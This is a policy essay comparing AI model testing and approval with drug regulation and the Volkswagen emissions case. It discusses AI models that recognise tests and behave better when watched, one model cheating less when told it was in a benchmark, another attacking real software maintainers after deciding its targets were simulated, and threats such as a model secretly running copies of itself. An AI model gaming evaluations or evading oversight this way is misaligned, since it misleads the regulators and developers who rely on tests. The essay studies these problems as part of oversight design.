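To use the reweighting formula, a regulator would also need to know how often a model misbehaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and 5% of real tasks, and misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. It would then misbehave in about 0.3% of tests and 4.8% of real tasks. If it misbehaved equally often either way, the suspicion would make no difference. The regulator could estimate the two rates separately if it knew when the model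 suspected a test, but only 40 tests in every 1,000 would provide evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

In practice, the regulator can't reliably sort the tests in this way, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam remarked on being tested in safety tests and in ordinary use, and gives similar rates for all but one kind of test. This is a sensible check, since a large difference would suggest that the tests were unrealistic. But the report warns that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

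Experiments on the effect of test awareness have given mixed results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In each situation, an agent working on a long task came across something like a warning or restriction and had to decide how to respond. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, contrary to what one might expect.

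Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured changed the results a great deal, and telling them something false about its purpose changed the results in the opposite direction. The models that most often misidentified the purpose also had the largest gaps between testing and use. For instance, a model that misidentifies a test as a measure of persistence might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real work.

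A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, had a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

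The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. It may not conflict with what Hsu and Arnesen found, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Even so, a regulator that saw only the 7% figure would have badly underestimated how often the model cheats on that task.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. This makes bad results easy to excuse. In July, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were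 simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behaviour is harder to interpret: newer models did better in this kind of test, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

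### Blinded patients

A defender of the drug precedent could point out that people also behave differently when someone is watching, and that drug trials work anyway. In one trial of inhalers for lung disease, the inhalers recorded the time of every puff, but some patients did not know this. About three in ten of those patients fired more than 100 puffs within three hours at least once, apparently to make the inhaler look well used at their next clinic visit.

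Researchers have good ways of dealing with such behaviour. They can choose an endpoint that nobody can fake, such as death. They also compare two groups of patients who both know they are in a trial, so the effect of being watched largely cancels out. Blinding then keeps patients and doctors from learning who is getting the drug. In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, neurologists who knew which treatment each patient was getting saw an apparent benefit from one of the treatments, but neurologists who did not know saw none.

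Methods such as blinding and comparison groups protect a drug trial's results from the effects of people's behaviour. An AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently when it is being watched, and a comparison group can't cancel that out. To blind the model, testers would have to hide the whole test from it. Drug researchers never have to hide a whole trial from patients, and in most trials they aren't allowed to, because patients have to consent to taking part.

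### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Car emissions testing provides a closer precedent. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel hardly moving, as happens when a car is driven on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

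Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem without looking at the software. They used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, and published the results in 2014. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed fix, but California regulators found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

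Regulators punished Volkswagen and changed the tests. The company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Within days of making the case public, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add unannounced tests under any conditions a driver might normally meet. The European Union had already been planning tests on public roads, and began requiring them for new models in 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests, partly because traffic, weather and hills make road results less consistent.

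An AI regulator could copy some of this by keeping its tests secret, changing them often and comparing the results with behaviour in ordinary use. A large difference, whatever its cause, would be grounds for withholding approval until the developer explained it.

Other parts of the response to Volkswagen carry over less well to AI. The company's engineers deliberately wrote the code that detected tests, so a court could punish the company, and investigators could find the code and see what it did. An AI model can become test-aware without anyone writing such code, because a model that learns to understand text will also learn what tests look like. Its developer may be as uncertain as the regulator about how the model uses that knowledge.

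A road test is also easier to make realistic than a test of an AI model. The researchers didn't have to simulate a road, and the car's software couldn't detect the equipment in the back. Every drive produced exhaust, so a few days of driving revealed the problem, whereas a model's worst behaviour may depend on an opportunity that rarely comes up.

### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues propose starting with real conversations between users and an earlier model. The researchers remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for various kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers choose the conversations at random, so each kind of request appears about as often as in real use and they don't need to know in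 advance which kinds matter.

They tried this on several releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In these tests, GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, far closer than in conventional tests. The forecasts of misbehaviour were useful but uneven. In 13 cases, some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after a release. The method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change.

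Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error concerned replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from small differences between the test set-up and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

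Agents are harder to test this way because they open files, run programs and send requests to other computers. The researchers can't let an unreleased model do all this on live systems, so they had another model simulate the responses the agent would have received. A third model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model also had a copy of the original code and records of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A more capable model might still notice something this one missed.

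Conversations with an old model also can't show what people will do with a new model's abilities, and a regulator would need access to those conversations. Forecasts based on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The public data may be good enough for an outside check on common problems in chatbots, but nobody has shown that this method works for agents.

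### Other remedies

Researchers can also study what a model does in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between its safety tests and real use. Evidence from real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but it is available only once people are using the model. Its value before approval therefore depends on how gradually the developer releases the model and how closely anyone monitors its use.

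Testers could instead look for test awareness in a model's internal activity, though interpretability tools are not yet reliable enough to determine whether it is present. Anthropic's team did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when they weakened the activity linked to test awareness. But according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a model's internal signs of recognising a test, its remarks about the test and its change of behaviour can vary partly independently. Testers who find one of these therefore can't assume the others are present.

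To check tools that detect test awareness, researchers need a model they already know is test-aware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to behave in a recognisably different way when it infers it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. A tool that can't detect test awareness in this model is clearly inadequate, but one that can might still miss it in a model that became test-aware during ordinary training.

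A developer could also accept that its model will recognise tests and train it to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles, and adds that Claude may say when it suspects a test. If the training worked, test awareness would no longer distort the results. But the developer would have to show that it had worked, which would require knowing how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

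*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that all these remedies eventually depend on data from real use, because researchers need it to check that a test is realistic or that an internal signal means what they think it means. Developers can collect such data fairly safely for everyday misbehaviour, but not for the most serious kinds. Nobody can run a trial with loss of control as its endpoint, and a model will probably have the chance to do that much harm only once it is in use.

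## Gradual release and monitoring after approval

Drug regulators also have to learn some things from real use. They try to keep the number of patients small while they know little about a drug, and they continue collecting evidence after approving it. An AI developer that can't test everything before release could do the same.

### Small numbers first

Suppose a new drug kills 1 in every 1,000 people who take it, and nobody knows this yet. The number of deaths to expect is

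deaths = risk × number of people who take the drug before someone stops it

Suppose a drug kills one in every 1,000 people who take it. A Phase I trial with 50 people would probably have no deaths, and a Phase III trial that gave the drug to 3,000 would have about three. If the trials missed the danger and a million people took the drug in its first year on sale, about 1,000 would die.

The rule of three suggests how fast use can grow. If n people have taken a drug without suffering a particular harm, the risk is probably no higher than 3/n. If g times as many people take it at the next stage, the number of cases there should be no more than about

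(3 / n) × (g × n) = 3g

A regulator that lets use grow tenfold at each stage therefore accepts up to about 30 cases at the next one. If use only doubles, the figure is up to about six. Doubling is safer but slower, since going from 1,000 users to a billion takes about 20 doublings but only six tenfold steps.

The calculation assumes that early users resemble later ones and that someone notices the harm before the next stage begins. Drug trials don't fully meet either condition. They leave out many of the sickest patients, as the spironolactone trial did. Most pivotal trials also enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Trials that short can't detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

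### Watching a drug on sale

Once a drug is on the market, FDA relies heavily on adverse event reports. Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect voluntarily. A manufacturer that hears of a serious and unexpected one must report it within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug was to blame. The agency receives roughly two million reports a year, so reviewers use statistics to find harms that come up unusually often with one drug:

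reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the harm / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 40 of the 2,000 reports about a drug (2%) mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio is 4. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is 2 or higher. The ratio doesn't measure risk, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. Most side effects also go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of underreporting in 2006, and the median rate was 94%.

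If the reports look serious, FDA can require another study or change the label. The strongest label change is a boxed warning at the top. FDA can also restrict who may prescribe the drug or, as a last resort, take it off the market, though the company usually withdraws it first.

Reports of side effects work well for detecting a rare and distinctive harm, such as the folded bowels that doctors noticed in babies who had received RotaShield, but badly for detecting that a drug makes a common illness more common.

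### Vioxx

The best-known example is the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after trials in about 5,000 patients showed no clear sign of heart trouble. It relieved arthritis pain about as well as older drugs such as naproxen, and Merck wanted to show that it was easier on the stomach.

Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or a high dose of rofecoxib. In the results, published in November 2000, patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach complications, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said protects the heart as aspirin does. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or rofecoxib had caused them.

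The explanation that naproxen protected the heart was weak even then. To account for a fivefold difference on its own, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. There were so few cases that the true figure might have been as low as about 40%, but even aspirin prevents only perhaps a third. FDA added the heart attack results to Vioxx's label in April 2002, and doctors went on prescribing it.

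The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck gave 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps either rofecoxib or a placebo to see whether the drug would prevent new polyps. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo, and the difference became clear only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval, when some 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because they applied the extra risk found in studies to the number of people taking the drug.

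Adverse event reports could hardly have revealed the problem, because older people with arthritis often have heart attacks anyway and few doctors would have suspected a painkiller. Finding it required a long randomised trial with a placebo group, which Merck was running for another reason.

### How well the monitoring works

Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of them had a safety event, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety announcements and only three withdrawals. The rate was higher among drugs that received accelerated approval and those that the FDA approved close to its deadline.

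A new warning can mean that the monitoring worked, so a share of one third is not necessarily alarming. The share also depends heavily on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found a later safety action for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, but it counted additions to the label's ordinary list of warnings as safety actions. Only two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

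The record on follow-up studies is worse. Until 2007, FDA could only ask companies to promise such studies. Congress then gave it the power to require them and to fine companies that didn't comply, as Mezher (2017) explains in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. FDA required at least one study for 97 of 110 new drugs approved between 2009 and 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

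In *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, Moore and Furberg (2014) examined the follow-up studies for the 20 drugs that FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had met 26 of 85 commitments. Eight of the drugs had gone through a faster review. According to Healio's *Expedited FDA reviews examined in new study* (2013), companies had tested these eight in fewer patients, and safety questions about them were still open. FDA had in effect approved them sooner on the promise of later evidence, and it was still waiting for that evidence.

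More recent figures look better. Companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). But the researchers counted only safety and efficacy trials that FDA had attached at the time of approval, and only 59 of the 370 drugs had such trials. Companies had also published results less often for safety trials (75%) than for efficacy trials (94%).

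The 2007 law may also have led FDA to act faster. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019. Among drugs that were subject to an FDA safety action within five years of approval, the typical time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 years after it. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 21 months, or 1.75 years, so at FDA's faster pace the first official warning about it would have come at about the time OpenAI removed it.

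### Releasing a model in stages

An AI developer can expose people to a model in similar steps. Its own staff use the model first, then a few selected testers, then a limited group of customers, and finally everyone.

Anthropic stopped partway through this sequence in April 2026. It withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, as Goldstein recounts for the Council on Foreign Relations. Instead, Anthropic gave access to several dozen organisations that make or maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had anything similar.

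Anthropic's limited release reduced the danger from later models, because every flaw its partners repaired was one fewer for those models to exploit. An early drug trial can't do this, since treating the patients in a Phase II trial doesn't make the drug any less dangerous for the next patients. However, the limited release was a weak test of misuse. Anthropic chose partners with good reasons to behave responsibly, so their use of the model couldn't show what criminals would do with it.

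In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The waiting period is more like an early drug trial than the pause is, because it limits what the company does with a model before any customer has it. But a drug company needs the FDA's permission to begin human trials, while Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough.

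### Harm before release and after recall

Unlike a drug locked in a company's freezer, an unreleased model can hurt the public, because developers use their newest models as agents inside the company, with access to code and computers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers may arise at this stage. For example, a model might secretly run copies of itself on the company's machines, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points to an incident this year involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The problem arose long before the final version of the model, so testing that version could not have caught it.

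Companies have sometimes reacted to such dangers by halting work on unreleased models. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders would normally find it hard to know that a pause was needed. Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company can hardly hide its trials, because it must register every drug under study with the FDA and depends on hospitals that answer to their own regulators. An AI company, however, can use a new model internally for months without outsiders knowing it exists.

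Theft is also a much bigger problem for AI than for drugs. A drug's formula is usually public in its patent, but a thief would still need a factory and a way to sell the pills. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it for almost nothing. Anthropic recently delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, largely to improve the security of its weights, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

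Limited release can fail in the same way. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, which lets outside researchers study the models and lets companies run them on their own computers. But a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, pharmacies stopped selling it and patients ran out of pills, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using it, or strip out its safety training, whatever the developer later learns.

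Even when harm occurs, it may be impossible to trace to a model. A doctor can usually find out which drugs a patient has taken, but a company whose network has been broken into may never learn whether the attacker used a model, or which one. If a model makes ordinary fraud somewhat more common, the extra cases will look just like the rest, as the extra heart attacks from Vioxx did. A developer can search its own records for suspicious conversations, but it has no records from people who run the weights themselves.

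### Duties to report incidents

Governments have begun to require reports from AI developers. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for the first report: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach such as theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to someone's health.

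California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal use of models, which partly addresses Apollo's concern. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

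California's deadline matches the one for drug companies, but its definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. A drug company must report any serious and unexpected reaction. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. If a chatbot told a man with chest pain to rest and he died, the developer would probably not have to report the death in California. In Europe the developer might have to, but only if it learned of the death. The FDA's main independent source of reports is patients' doctors, and AI has no comparable profession.

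Amodei has defended SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the right place to start, because they give lawmakers evidence on which to base stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that, by his own estimate, very powerful AI could be only a year or two away, which leaves little time to collect evidence and then pass a law. Experience with drugs supports this objection. Three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress gave FDA the power to require follow-up studies, and five years after that, companies were still behind on many of them.

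### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October, six people from METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with programmers, have worked inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

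METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it.

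FDA reviewers also see trade secrets that the public doesn't, so secrecy alone doesn't make such a review worthless. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check which one fits best. Secrecy also varies with the subject. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI redacted almost nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions about the risks from AI agents used inside those companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

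OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain publicly what limited its work. If Apollo couldn't do this, readers might assume that a report of no problems meant there were none. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

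OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that OpenAI has chosen credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise.

These evaluators have one advantage over FDA, which doesn't keep staff in drug companies' laboratories, because they can watch a model being trained and used long before anyone proposes to sell it. But AI companies choose their evaluators and set the terms, whereas a drug company can't choose its inspector. Access also isn't enough by itself. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal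 AI Tools* (2026). Other researchers can't repeat six people's experience of working at Anthropic the way they can repeat a drug trial from its protocol.

### Learner plates for medical AI

Medical regulators are considering a more formal kind of gradual release. On 10 September, a commission set up by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, proposed that hospitals first use a new medical AI model under close supervision and tight limits. Its maker would get fuller authorisation once the model had performed well with real patients, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The proposal is similar to Britain's rules for learner drivers, who must display a red L on the car and have an experienced driver beside them.

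The commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use, and a public database where patients can look up incidents involving a particular device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that early use would take place with healthcare providers that had shown they were ready, and that manufacturers who broke the rules could face fines. The government has not yet formally responded. Jennifer Dixon, whose foundation did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the health service has enough capacity and skill to do the monitoring.

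FDA is already trying a looser version. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected companies can offer certain digital health products to patients in a new Medicare payment scheme before FDA has authorised them. The pilot excludes products that could pose a serious risk, and clinicians must supervise the treatment. In return, the companies collect data on how patients do, send FDA interim reports (perhaps every six months), and eventually apply for authorisation in the normal way. FDA expects to take up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine.

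The pilot covers more than AI, but it has begun to include generative products. According to MedTech Dive, one of the first four participants, Limbic, offers therapy for anxiety and depression through phone calls with an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician. The FDA says in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the products in the pilot work.

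It may be hard to tell from the pilot whether the services work. Many people with depression improve within a few months whatever treatment they get, so unless the companies include a comparison group, their data could make a useless service look effective. FDA may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethical review, which protect patients in ordinary trials. The pilot is better suited to discovering harms than to proving benefits, but even discovering harms requires someone to notice when the underlying model changes. FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI raises the possibility that device makers would have to monitor the foundation model as well as their own product, according to the law firm Katten.

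Both schemes depend on a stated use and a professional who can step in. A developer could reproduce those conditions for a chatbot that a hospital offers to its nurses, but not for one that millions of people use alone at home.

### Faster than any drug

An optimist can reply that AI developers are able to monitor their products much better than drug companies ever could. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can record what the model does, search millions of conversations in a day for a newly discovered fault, and change every copy at once. Merck took almost four years after the VIGOR results to withdraw Vioxx, while OpenAI took three days to begin reversing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

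For many everyday faults, this advantage probably outweighs the weakness of testing before release. But AI products reach people much faster than drugs do. If a million patients take a pill every day for five years, they take about 1.8 billion pills. A chatbot used a billion times a day passes that number within two days, so a developer that fixes a fault in three days may still have exposed people to it more often than five years of pills would have.

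Fixing a fault can also introduce another. Going back to the previous version is fairly safe because people have already used it widely, but a new patch has no such record. A patch also can't fix copies of the model whose weights have been stolen or published, or undo an attack that has already happened.

Developers can reduce the exposure by giving each update to a small share of users first. If a system is used a billion times a day, an update given to 1% of users would be used 30 million times in three days instead of 3 billion. OpenAI had tested the flattering update on a small share of its users before releasing it to everyone. The results looked good, partly because people liked the flattery, and nobody had set up a measurement that would count it as a harm.

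## The power to refuse approval, and what it costs

A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new drug, and Carpenter and Ezell call the regulator's power to refuse it a veto. No official had that power over OpenAI's release of the flattering update. A government can require testing without having a veto. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, developers of very large models had to report safety test results, but officials could not block a release because of them.

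### What a veto adds to testing

Companies would test their products even if nobody made them, but they would usually stop sooner than a regulator would like. Suppose a company thinks its new product is as likely to be harmful as safe. It would make $1 billion from a safe product and lose $500 million on a harmful one, mostly in lawsuits. If it sells the product untested, its expected profit is

0.5 × $1 billion − 0.5 × $500 million = $250 million

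A test costs $50 million. Safe products pass it 90% of the time and harmful ones 30% of the time. If the company tests once and drops any product that fails, its expected profit rises to $325 million. A second test would lower that to about $303 million, so the company stops at one. A product that passes has a 75% chance of being safe.

Now suppose a regulator refuses any product that is less than 95% likely to be safe. The company has to run three independent tests, after which the product is 96% likely to be safe. The company still expects a profit of about $255 million, so the product is worth developing. The chance that it sells a harmful product falls from 15% to 1.4%, but the chance that it abandons a safe one rises from 5% to 14%.

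A company stops testing early because much of the harm from its product falls on other people. Carpenter and Ezell expect a regulator to set a higher standard than the company would, which gives the company a reason to test more and in the way the regulator wants. They add that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from these tests, not from the agency's decision.

A regulator with a veto also sees results that a company would rather not publish. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in medical journals. FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, about half, but 94% of the trials published in journals looked positive, because most of the disappointing ones had gone unpublished or been presented as successes.

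Finally, a drug company has to keep coming back to FDA, because its patents expire and most of its future profit depends on drugs the agency hasn't approved yet. A company that the agency trusts may get its next drug approved sooner, and one caught hiding data can expect closer scrutiny. An AI developer would have a similar reason to behave well, since it replaces its main product every few months. But because its competitors release models just as often, it would also be more tempted to hide a problem that might delay a release by a month.

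### How approval produced knowledge

The need for approval has also made companies learn more about their drugs. The AI Now Institute credits the FDA's demands with building a field of expertise. The agency publishes much of what companies submit, along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts theirs.

The 1962 amendments required proof that drugs worked, which led FDA to check drugs already in pharmacies, with help from the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 the review had covered about 3,400 products, and FDA had found more than 1,000 of them ineffective, including some that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

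The FDA's history supports the view that the power to refuse approval is one way of getting explanations. People who cite drugs in defence of opaque AI usually assume instead that regulators have learned to tolerate the lack of them. If a developer could not sell its model until it had shown that the model didn't pass tests merely by recognising them as tests, it would have a strong commercial reason to pay for research on that problem.

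Refusing approval can't produce an explanation that nobody knows how to give, but regulators can sometimes speed up a method's development by demanding its results. Randomised trials were fairly unusual in 1962 and became routine partly because companies needed them for approval. Statisticians already knew how to run those trials, though, whereas nobody yet knows how to fully explain an AI system.

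More disclosure also has drawbacks. The institute notes that start-ups may be more reluctant than large companies to reveal details of a product they are still developing. It also warns that an agency's leaders could use secrecy to protect their decisions from criticism.

### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose a new model would bring a benefit B if nothing goes badly wrong, and cause a loss L if something does. If the chance of serious harm is p, the expected value of approving the model is

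(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is greater than zero when

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss would be ten times the benefit, a regulator should approve the model when the chance of serious harm is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the loss would be a million times the benefit, the limit is about one in a million.

In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how high a chance the FDA should accept that an ineffective drug passes its trial. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, they put the best limit at about 24%, because patients who will soon die without an effective drug lose little by trying one that doesn't work and a great deal by missing one that does.

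The limit determines how much evidence a regulator needs. Suppose experts start out thinking there is a 1 in 5 chance that a model would cause serious harm. A safe model would pass every test, and a dangerous one has a 1 in 20 chance of passing any given test. One pass lowers the chance of harm to about 1.2%, well under the 9% limit. To get below one in a million, the model would have to pass five independent tests of this kind.

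The tests probably wouldn't be independent, since a model that recognises one may recognise the rest. If a dangerous model has a 1 in 100 chance of passing every test the regulator can devise, the chance of harm can't fall below about 0.25%, however many tests the regulator runs. Approval then makes sense only if the loss is less than about 400 times the benefit. If the loss could be larger, the regulator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way of checking the model's internal workings. It could also try to reduce the loss, for example by forbidding the developer to publish the weights, so that someone could still switch the model off.

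Regulators don't have to choose between approving a product today and banning it forever. They can ask for more tests, which is worthwhile if

reduction in p × L > benefit lost while waiting

Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion a year but might cause a loss of $1 trillion. Six months of further testing and repairs would cost $5 billion in lost benefits, so they would be justified if they lowered the chance of that loss by more than half a percentage point. The $10 billion is only what the new model would add over the old one, which people could keep using during the delay.

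The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. AI Now complains that policymakers focus on the risks of AI and collect little evidence about its benefits, which leaves B almost as uncertain as p. L can also be abused. If someone insists that the loss would be infinite, the limit is zero and no model could ever be approved. Carpenter and Ezell warn against a rule like that, which lets an imagined horrific outcome justify the strictest response.

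The rule also adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. A regulator might reasonably demand a lower p than the formula gives when the people in danger have not agreed to the risk, as with an AI-assisted attack.

Even with rough numbers, the formula helps explain why people disagree so sharply about approval. Someone who thinks the worst realistic outcome is a wave of online fraud can accept a 5% risk for a very useful model, but someone who thinks a model could kill millions of people can't, and perhaps no existing test would satisfy them.

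### What has to be in place

Carpenter and Ezell list several other conditions that allow approval regulation to work for medicines, besides a clearly defined product, measurable risks and help from doctors, insurers and courts. The regulator knows which company is responsible for each drug and can see whether that company runs the required tests. It would probably notice if somebody developed and sold a drug in secret, and there are few enough companies for it to oversee.

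Frontier AI meets a few of these conditions. The leading developers are well known, and training a frontier model takes so much computing that the owners of large datacentres could report it. But people can alter an existing model for much less than it costs to train one. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways a regulator could be ill-informed. It might never learn that a laboratory exists, see only some of a laboratory's tests, or examine the original model but not a modified version. It might also see every test and still be misled because the tests missed something.

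Supervision also takes many people, and nobody watches AI developers as closely as regulators watch banks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that the Federal Reserve gets hundreds of measurements from each bank every quarter.

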